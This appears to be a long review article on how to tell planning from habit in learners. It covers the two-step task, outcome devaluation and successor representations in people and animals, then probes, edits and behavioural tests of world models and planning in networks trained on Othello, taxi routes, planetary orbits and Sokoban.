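In the first step, a participant chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to, say, a red screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time. For B, the percentages are reversed. In the second step, the participant chooses between two more options on that screen and either wins money or doesn't. The screen probabilities never change, but the chances of winning drift slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the participant has to keep learning.

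Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen by the rare route, and wins. Assume that they had valued everything at 0.5 and that a win moves a value halfway to 1. The simplest model-free learner credits the win to A. The value of A rises to 0.75 while B's stays at 0.5, so this learner repeats A. A model-based learner credits the win to the blue screen, and then works out what each first choice is worth:

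A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

This learner switches to B because B is the better way to get back to blue. The same reasoning applies to the other kinds of trial.

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common route, win | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare route, win | Repeats | Switches |
| Common route, no win | Switches | Switches |
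| Rare route, no win | Switches | Repeats |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people for 201 trials each and found signs of both methods. People were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, as a model-free learner would be, but the effect of winning also depended on the route. In their fitted formula, which mixed the two methods, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that researchers had linked to model-free learning, reflected both methods in similar proportions.

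### Model-free learners that pass the test

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated the task in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* and found that planning gives almost no advantage. The planner and the simple model-free learner both won about 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning doesn't improve performance in the original task. Animals therefore have little reason to plan, so researchers who wanted to test them changed the task. In Akam and colleagues' simplified version, common routes occur 80 per cent of the time and there is no second choice. One screen gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swap every 50 trials. In this version the planner won 65 per cent of the time and the simple model-free learner won 59 per cent.

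On this version, however, the simple model-free learner produced part of the model-based pattern, although it ignored the routes. This happened because the learner's preferences tend to differ before different kinds of trial. A win by the rare route follows 16 per cent of wrong first choices but only 4 per cent of right ones. Wrong choices are more common when the learner has only a weak preference, and a weak preference is easily reversed on the next trial. Akam and colleagues removed the false pattern by including in the analysis whether each choice had been correct. The effect was tiny in the original task, so it can't explain the human results. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise show that fairly small changes in design can make purely model-free learners look model-based.

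Correcting the analysis doesn't help with learners that use a richer summary of the recent past. One of Akam and colleagues' simulated learners treats the last outcome and its location as a cue. By model-free trial and error, it learns to choose A after a win on red or a loss on blue, and B after a win on blue or a loss on red. These four responses match the model-based column of the table exactly. The learner can be distinguished from a model-based one only because it ignores trials before the last one.

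A more sophisticated learner keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently more likely to give a reward. Which screen is better is a latent state, meaning that the learner can't see it and has to infer it. With reward probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, a reward on blue multiplies the odds in favour of blue by 4, and the learner then allows for a small chance that the screens have swapped. It follows a fixed rule of choosing B if blue is probably better. It was rewarded about as often as the planner, and earlier trials influenced its choices in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to 100,000 simulated trials, but real experiments provide far less data.

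The latent-state learner has a model of which screen gives rewards and how often that changes, but it never predicts where A or B will lead. The routes are only implicit in its rule for choosing. It is therefore model-free in the sense that matters for the two-step task.

Such rules take a long time to learn, because the learner has to experience many swaps. Daw and colleagues gave their participants only 50 practice trials and told them that each first option mostly led to one of the screens. Akam and colleagues therefore doubt that latent-state rules explain most of the human results. Animals and artificial networks that train for thousands of trials are much more likely to learn such rules.

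### Planners that look like a mixture

The test can also make a planner look model-free. Suppose a planner thinks the routes may change, so one rare transition raises their estimate of the chance that A leads to blue from 30 to 80 per cent. After the win in the first example, they would value A at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70, slightly above B's 0.675. They would repeat A, as a model-free learner would, although they had worked out the consequences of both choices. Akam and colleagues simulated planners that revised their beliefs about the routes this quickly, and winning had a large effect on their choices whichever route they had taken.

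In 2020, Feher da Silva and Hare found that many people misunderstand the two-step task. Purely model-based learners with mistaken ideas about the task could look as if they were mixing model-based and model-free learning, and people given fuller instructions made mostly model-based choices. Planning in larger units may have a similar effect. Someone who treats "A, then the left-hand option" as a single action may repeat the whole sequence after it wins. The weights of 61 and 39 per cent therefore describe how well two particular formulas fit people's choices, and some of the apparent habit may come from planning with a wrong or unexpected model.

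### A network with frozen weights

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent neural network on a version of the task. The network had 48 units, whose activity carried over from one step to the next and so acted as a memory. At each step it received its last action, the last reward and the current screen. A model-free algorithm adjusted its connection weights over 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 more episodes.

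With its weights frozen, the network could adapt to new rewards only through changes in its activity. It did adapt, and its choices followed the model-based pattern with no sign of a mixture. In effect, one learning algorithm had produced a second, quite different one. This is called meta-reinforcement learning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reported the same pattern in an earlier version of the experiment, where the network's performance fell to chance when the researchers withheld information about rewards.

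The pattern doesn't establish that model-free training had produced a planner. Akam and colleagues had offered other explanations for it, as the 2016 paper noted. In the 2018 experiment, the network's internal signals of surprise about rewards also closely matched those of a model-based algorithm. But that algorithm itself tracked which screen was giving rewards, so the match couldn't distinguish a planner from a latent-state learner. Because the routes stayed the same in every episode, training could build the rule "if blue is giving rewards, choose B" into the weights without the network having to represent where B leads.

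Later work supports this simpler explanation. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (2022), Ji-An and Mattar trained networks of this kind and compared their choices with several models. The planner and the latent-state learner fitted best overall, but only the latent-state learner matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial. The networks also resembled it more as training went on.

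Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, measured how far each outcome shifted a trained network's preference. The size of the shift can distinguish the two mechanisms even when they favour the same option. Apart from the allowance for a swap, a given outcome always changes the latent-state learner's odds by the same factor. A planner that learns the value of each screen changes its preference more when the outcome is further from the value it has learned. The network closely resembled the latent-state learner, with small deviations that depended on the network's earlier history.

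So the network had probably learned a model of how rewards move between the screens, and a policy that relied on the routes staying fixed. The experiment doesn't rule out that model-free training can produce planning, and researchers have since found evidence of it inside a network trained that way to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

One remedy is to let the routes change as well. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which the common and rare routes occasionally swap. A win on blue then no longer means that B is the better choice, so the simple rules fail. A network could still succeed without looking ahead if it tracked which screen is more rewarding and which way the routes run, and learned a response to each of the four combinations. Unlike the original network, it would need to hold information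 about the current routes.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

Outcome devaluation is an older and more direct test. An animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food pellet and a second lever for another. Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness. The animal can then press either lever again, but neither delivers food, so it can't learn the new value of each lever by trying it.

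An animal that predicts which flavour each lever produces should prefer the lever for the flavour that is still good. A model-free animal has stored only how much reward each lever gave in the past, so it should press both equally. The test uses two levers because illness might make the animal less keen to press anything. According to Akam and colleagues, animals usually pass the test early in training but can fail it after a lot of practice, which researchers often interpret as a shift from planning to habit.

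Passing the test shows that the animal has stored a link between each lever and its flavour, and can combine that link with new information. This is stronger evidence than the two-step pattern, because the animal has had no chance to learn a new response to the levers. But passing requires only predicting which flavour follows each press. The animal may still be unable to use a longer chain of events, or to adjust when the chain changes.

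### Changing rewards and changing routes

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes two tests that use longer chains. Suppose people see pictures 1, 2 and 3 in order and then receive £10, and on other trials see pictures 4, 5 and 6 and receive £1. They then see the sequences only from picture 2 or 5 onward. In one condition the rewards have swapped, so picture 3 now leads to £1 and picture 6 to £10. In the other, the routes have swapped, so picture 2 leads to 6 and picture 5 to 3, but each final picture pays what it did before. Finally, people choose between starting at picture 1 and picture 4.

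Picture 4 is now the right choice in both conditions. A planner can work this out by following each chain to its end. A model-free learner with only a stored value for each starting picture still chooses picture 1, because it hasn't started from either picture since the change.

A third kind of learner passes one test and fails the other. It stores a successor representation, which records how often it expects to visit each later state from its present one. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how such a learner can make flexible choices without simulating each step. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting in s, with later visits usually counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there, then the value of s is

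V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′).

In the example, the learner expects one visit to picture 3 after picture 1, so picture 1 is worth £10 if we ignore the discount for delay. When the rewards swap, the learner changes R for pictures 3 and 6, and the formula immediately lowers picture 1 to £1 and raises picture 4 to £10. When the routes swap, the learner fails because, as *Reward Bases* explains, it updates the stored visits for a state only when it leaves that state. It has seen picture 2 lead to picture 6, but its stored visits for picture 1 still include one to picture 3, so it keeps valuing picture 1 at £10.

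*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* points out that a learner can acquire these expected visits with model-free methods. The resulting learner has an explicit model, in that it uses stored predictions to choose. But those predictions summarise whole journeys under its usual behaviour, and it can't rebuild them from individual steps. The two-step task can't distinguish this learner from a planner because only one transition follows the first choice, so the expected visits after A are 0.7 for red and 0.3 for blue, the same numbers the planner uses.

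In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported that people adapt to changed rewards more readily than to changed routes. People would do this if they relied partly on stored expected visits, but they would also do this if they planned and were slow to revise their beliefs about routes. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, which corrects 90 per cent of each error about rewards but only 30 per cent of each error about transitions. In the example with the pictures, it would adapt to the new rewards after seeing each changed sequence once, and to the new routes after seeing each one twice. Showing people the changed sequences more often would help to separate the explanations, because the slow planner would learn the new routes, whereas a learner with only stored expected visits would keep choosing picture 1 until it started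 from picture 1 again.

### Language models

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the two-step task to assess Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. It argues that any agent performing the task needs a memory, a way to learn from feedback and a way to evaluate first choices using an internal representation of the routes. Akam and colleagues' simulations contradict the last requirement, because their latent-state learner does as well as a planner without evaluating choices that way. So a language model that reproduces human choices in this task needn't be planning. Its training text probably also includes descriptions of the task and of the pattern that counts as model-based.

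Another test comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how animals learn without rewards. Animals that had explored a maze with no food in it improved abruptly once food appeared, so they had already learned something about the maze. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models, which improved while exploring without rewards and improved further when rewards were available. This shows that the models could learn without rewards, but not that they had learned where their actions led. Practice might instead have improved their general approach to the tasks.

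In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner (2025) studied the internals of small language models trained to move around grids. A model that learned to predict random walks developed something like a map, with an internal record of position that no longer depended on the past directions. Models trained to produce shortest paths kept relying on those directions. Baumgartner confirmed the difference by intervening inside the networks. Training an agent only to reach goals efficiently may therefore produce a less reusable representation than letting it explore, and the goal-trained agent would probably adapt less well if the routes changed.

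The labels "model-based" and "model-free" are harder to apply to language models that reason in writing before they act. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses when model-free training will favour "thinking", which it treats as improving the policy for one or more steps before acting. If an agent writes out the likely consequences of each option and uses them to choose, its choice is model-based, even if a model-free algorithm trained it to do so.

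A devaluation test for such an agent would have to keep the new value separate from the original practice. If researchers put in the prompt both which tool produces which outcome and that one outcome is now harmful, the agent can choose correctly from the prompt alone. They could instead train the agent to use two tools that produce different outcomes, then teach it in separate training that one outcome has become harmful, without mentioning the tools. They would then record which tool it chooses before it sees either outcome again. If it avoids the tool that produces the harmful outcome, it must have stored what each tool does.

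## Sequence models of taxi routes, board games and orbits

In the two-step task, one simulated learner couldn't see directly which screen was currently giving rewards, but it inferred this and won more often as a result. Training a network only to predict the next item in a sequence can favour the same kind of inference. Language models learn mostly this way, so researchers have asked whether they build world models of whatever their training text describes.

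### What next-token prediction requires

A token is one item in a sequence, such as a word, a move in a game or a turn on a route. Next-token training adjusts a network's weights to raise the probability that the network gives to the token that came next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that if the tokens alternate between an agent's actions and its observations, the network can learn a policy by predicting the actions and learn how the environment responds by predicting the observations.

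The next token may also depend on a hidden state that isn't in the sequence. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use the example of a walker on a row of squares. Suppose there are five squares and the walker starts on square 1. The sequence lists the walker's random moves (left, right or stay) but not the squares. On the three middle squares, each move has a probability of a third. The walker can't go left from square 1 or right from square 5, so on those squares the two remaining moves have a probability of a half each. A network can match these probabilities only if its predictions depend on the walker's square, which it has to work out from the moves.

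Legal predictions are much weaker evidence that it has done so. A common test checks whether the network's most probable next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the walker's moves, and all scored 100 per cent on this test. But "stay" is legal everywhere, so a network that always predicted "stay" would also score 100 per cent. Even a complete list of the legal next moves doesn't distinguish squares 2, 3 and 4. They differ only in which longer sequences of moves are legal. For example, two lefts in a row are legal from square 3 but not from square 2.

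An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), proves that a network has learned all the rules if it gives a positive probability to exactly the legal tokens after every possible history. This is because every legal sequence is a chain of legal steps. Near-perfect prediction guarantees much less. In a version of Connect Four where players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full, a program that always gave each column a probability of one seventh would have no information about the board. Yet if the columns were 1,000 rows high, it would predict a legal move for more than 99 per cent of board positions.

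### A board inside Othello-GPT

One way around this problem is to look inside the network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

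Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. Neither was given the rules or shown a board. The first version's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the first version's accuracy, because when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02 per cent.

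They then trained probes, small separate networks that predict the contents of each square from the main network's internal activity. At the best layer, the probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares for the network trained on random games and 9.4 per cent for the one trained on championship games. For an untrained network, they misclassified about a quarter. These probes were complex enough that they might have been working out part of the board themselves, and simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums, did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes trained to predict ownership instead of colour reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

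A probe can read information that the network does not use for its predictions, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's internal activity until the probe's readout showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that legal play cannot reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit, adding a fixed pattern of activity at each layer.

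The network therefore uses its record of the board, which makes this better evidence than decoding alone. But the record describes the present position. The network must in effect apply the rule for changing discs to keep the record correct, but this doesn't show that it can work out how the board would look after a move it hasn't made. Researchers have used a Sokoban-playing agent to test the further question of whether a network uses a decoded model to choose actions.

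Later research suggests that the network computes the board with many local rules. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer with eight layers has too few steps of computation to update the board after each move, as a program normally would, in a game of up to 60 moves. Other researchers traced the calculation and concluded that it was probably a "bag of heuristics", a result that Vafa and colleagues cited in 2025. One rule applies when a player has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied. It makes the network more likely to record B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule doesn't apply to other parts of the board. It is sometimes wrong, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

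Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settles on the right legal moves before it represents the whole board correctly. Editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. A collection of local rules can still amount to an implicit model of the board if it produces the right position, but it may fail in positions unlike those that shaped the rules.

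Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello. They report that all seven learned the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99 per cent, so the result is not limited to one design.

### Two tests that look further ahead

Vafa and colleagues (2024) test, by examining only a network's outputs, how well it tracks hidden states. Their test relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which applies to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Under the theorem, once duplicate states are merged, any two states have at least one continuation (a sequence of tokens) that is legal from one but not from the other.

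The compression test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if the network gives each of its tokens a probability above 1 per cent. They generate 30 continuations after the first history, and the pair fails if the network does not allow all of them after the second.

The distinction test takes two histories, s₁ and s₂, that lead to different states. The true boundary between them consists of the shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂. For a walker on square 3 compared with one on square 2, "left, left" is part of the boundary. The network has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations that it allows after s₁ but not after s₂. The test gives two scores:

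recall = the share of the true boundary that the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂

precision = the share of the network's boundary that is really legal after s₁ but not after s₂.

Both tests are necessary. The Connect Four program allows any move after any sequence of moves, so it passes the compression test perfectly, but its recall on the distinction test is zero.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

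Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave the start, the destination and then a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

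For pairs of starts and destinations that weren't in the training data, between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were legal, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Probes could usually identify the current intersection from the networks' internal activity. The two new tests gave less favourable results.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
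|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on random walks had a perfect compression score when the researchers looked only one token ahead, but its score dropped to 50 per cent when they used full continuations.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Their program followed each route along real streets until it took an impossible turn, then added a false street, choosing the one that let the rest of the route continue furthest. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. The researchers then took correct routes and added random mistakes at the same rate as this network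 made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random slips. The start and end points for these maps came from all over Manhattan instead of typical taxi rides, and about a fifth of the network's routes were illegal, far more than in the original test.

Detours had clearer practical consequences. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached, then let the network continue. The table gives the percentage of routes that were legal all the way.

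| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest training routes averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes that long would contain at least one detour. The first network's success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was probably enough to ruin most of the routes that had one, whereas a driver with a map would find another way.

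### How much the tests demand

Some of the low scores may have a cause other than a faulty map. A driver with a perfect map who always takes the shortest route would almost never make a legal but wasteful turn, so a test that treats improbable turns as forbidden would imply that the driver thinks most streets are closed. The driver would do badly on both distinction scores, and the networks trained on shortest routes may have lost marks for the same reason. But the driver would pass the compression test, because the best way onward depends only on the present intersection and the destination, and would also cope with detours. The networks' results on compression and detours are therefore stronger evidence that they lacked a usable map.

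The compression test is strict in another way, since one mismatch in 30 continuations fails a pair. If each continuation independently had only a 2.3 per cent chance of a mismatch, the score would be 50 per cent with 30 continuations and 25 per cent with 60. But Vafa and colleagues found that the number of continuations made little difference to the score, so the mismatches must be concentrated in certain pairs of histories, which the network really does treat differently.

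A partial model may also be enough for a given task. The network trained on random walks failed half of the compression tests, yet 97 per cent of its routes were legal when half of its turns were replaced. Its incoherent map would matter little to someone who only wanted directions, but it would matter to someone using the network to learn the layout of Manhattan.

### Why random games gave better results

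The two Othello networks scored very differently on the same tests. The one trained on random games scored 98 per cent on compression and at least 99 per cent on both parts of the distinction test. The one trained on championship games scored 0 per cent on compression, and 65 and 27 per cent on the two parts of the distinction test. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, 97 per cent of the first network's games still contained no illegal moves, compared with 5 per cent of the second's.

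Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, attribute this to the coverage of the training data. Random play reaches all kinds of positions, so a shortcut that works only in sensible games soon produces errors, and training removes it. Expert players avoid most positions, so training on their games leaves such shortcuts uncorrected. This explanation is plausible and also fits the taxi networks, but the random data were much more plentiful too. There were nearly 180 times as many random Othello games as championship games, and about 30 times as many random walks as shortest routes. Training on equal numbers of random and expert games would separate the effects of coverage and quantity.

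The compression test is also less fair for a network trained on human games. When moves are random, the board contains everything that helps to predict the next one. In a championship game, earlier moves also give clues about the players' skill and preferences, so even an ideal predictor would sometimes make different predictions for the same board. This can't explain the illegal moves after detours, because legality depends only on the board.

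### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked what a trained network brings to a new task. A small set of examples always leaves many answers undetermined, and a learner's inductive bias is the way it fills these gaps. The researchers fine-tuned a network, meaning that they trained it a little further, separately on each of many small datasets in which the right answer depended only on the true state. If the network has learned the state, it should give similar answers for histories that lead to similar states, and usually different answers when the states differ.

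Their main example was planetary motion. The astronomer Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r².

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new orbits accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. After they fine-tuned it on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

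They also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. A simple method given the true state predicted well from the same examples. Next, they trained the network on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

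The search for a formula was a hard test because the recorded positions contained almost no information about the planet's mass, one of the three quantities in Newton's law. The path of a light planet around a heavy star doesn't depend on the planet's mass. The simpler method, which recovered the law every time, was given the masses. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the network two correct forces from each test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion should reveal both masses, and again got a wrong formula. In the solar system test, they had rescaled the forces so that mass didn't matter, which makes the failure there more convincing than the failure to find the formula.

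Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring bins are no more similar than those of distant ones, so it has to learn the geometry of space from scratch. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this geometry only roughly, and that its internal representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud. Without a good representation of distance, a network can't work out a force that depends on it.

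The bins also hide much of the force. If the steps are short, Newton's laws give the next position as approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

Gravity appears only in the last term. For the Earth, with observations a week apart, that term is about 0.015 of the Earth–Sun distance, and the bins were 0.014 wide. For a planet ten times as far out, the term is a hundredth as large. In the half of the data with weekly observations, a network usually couldn't have detected the force by comparing neighbouring positions, and fitting a curve through a long stretch of the orbit would have worked better.

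Liu and colleagues made three changes. They used continuous coordinates, added noise to past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up, and limited how far back the network could look. The first two changes produced a network that fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. With the third, it represented forces, as Newton's theory does. A network can therefore predict orbits accurately with at least two different world models, and its design influences which one it learns. The third change also builds in part of the Newtonian model, the assumption that only the recent past matters.

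### Enough of the board

Vafa and colleagues also ran their 2025 test on Othello, with new networks trained on 20 million games. On new tasks, the networks' outputs depended more on which moves were legal than on the exact board, so the networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the results often contained mistakes but still had the right set of legal moves. Vafa and colleagues describe the networks as recovering "enough of" the board to find those moves.

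This is to be expected, since the networks were trained only to predict the next move. They still learned useful information. After fine-tuning to judge which player had more discs, a transformer trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from random weights. When the researchers attached arbitrary labels to boards, however, the Othello-trained transformer was no better than the randomly initialised one at treating identical boards alike. Partial knowledge of the board can therefore help with some new tasks but not others.

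### Weak and strong world models in current systems

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish two senses of "world model". In the weak sense, a network has one if someone can decode the state of the world from its activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, affect what the network does and support generalisation to new situations. The taxi networks clearly had world models in the weak sense, since probes could identify the current intersection. Van Duijn and colleagues count the network trained on random Othello games as having one in the strong sense. Its model is coherent and affects what the network does, but the 2025 results make generalisation doubtful, at least for similar networks trained on the same kind of data.

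They conclude that large language models mostly have world models in the weak sense. Human writing covers only the parts of the world that people found worth describing, much as championship games cover only sensible positions. The models end up with something like a set of partly inconsistent sketches. Zhu likewise warns that ordinary language training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or long chains of events.

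The direct tests mostly involve older models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about how three people were seated. It solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but scored only 21 per cent on compression, often giving inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible. In 2025, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and a few values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor. The experiment used only five solar systems, and much more capable models have appeared since.

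More recent evidence from other tests supports the same conclusion. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey of world models for language agents, reports that leading models performed close to chance when they had to reason several steps ahead about the effects of actions in a physical setting, while people were highly accurate. It also finds that models fine-tuned to predict an environment consistently do much better than models that only receive instructions. This suggests that the general-purpose models lack practice with particular environments rather than the ability to learn them.

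An agent can keep its world model outside the network. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that it can write down a map, keep notes or run a program that simulates its surroundings. Zhu describes web-browsing agents that use a separate simulator to predict what an action will do. Such a model is explicit, and people can inspect it. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to check explicit world models written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and three other systems. The method runs each model and compares it with a reference model for up to three steps from the starting state, measuring how much of the reference the model covers and how much of the model's content is correct.

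An agent may have a correct map in its files but not use it. Researchers could test this by marking a street as closed on the map without telling the agent. An agent that plans with the map should avoid that street, just as Othello-GPT predicted different moves when Li and colleagues edited its internal representation of the board.

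## A Sokoban agent trained without a model

Othello-GPT was trained to continue lists of moves rather than to win, so it can't show whether a trained network uses a model to choose its own actions. Researchers have studied that question with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible.

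In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The model-free training made actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and never required the network to predict a board. The network's three layers run three times before each move and carry their activity over to the next move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, so its memory is laid out like the board. After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 84 per cent for an earlier agent that used an explicit model of the game.

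### Time to think

Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They reasoned that a planner should cope with unfamiliar puzzles, learn from few examples and do better with more time. Their agent did all three. When they made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels.

The agent also gives itself extra time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that their copy of it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within five steps of the start. Making the agent wait six steps before it moved removed about three-quarters of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path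 for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. The extra time seems to keep the agent from acting too soon. In levels that it solved only after waiting, without the wait it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

None of this is decisive, because a network that combined hundreds of rules of thumb about good and bad positions might also need several steps to settle on an answer. Waiting would then improve its choices, and training could teach it to delay moving, without the network representing any future moves. The meta-learning network in the two-step task also behaved like a planner, but a simpler rule described it better.

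### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The definition allows any method of prediction, so it doesn't require an explicit world model.

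They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only one layer's 32 numbers for that square and had just 160 adjustable weights, but it did far better than probes that received the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares helped very little, so the network stores this information square by square. A similar probe in the 2024 study predicted at least 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

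The answers, drawn on the board as arrows, usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several grew at once. In one level, the first route took a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This route looked short, but the box would have blocked the corridor and stopped the agent from getting behind the box. Over the next few rounds of computation, the arrows switched to a longer route that worked. They also changed when the researchers added or removed walls partway through a level.

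As the agent was made to wait for five steps, the decoded routes matched its later behaviour increasingly well. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could decode its routes well.

### Overwriting the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of about the same size.

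| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's pattern | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random pattern | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's pattern | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random pattern | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, so simply disturbing the short route may explain some of the successes. The box edits in the third layer are the clearest result, because random patterns almost never worked there.

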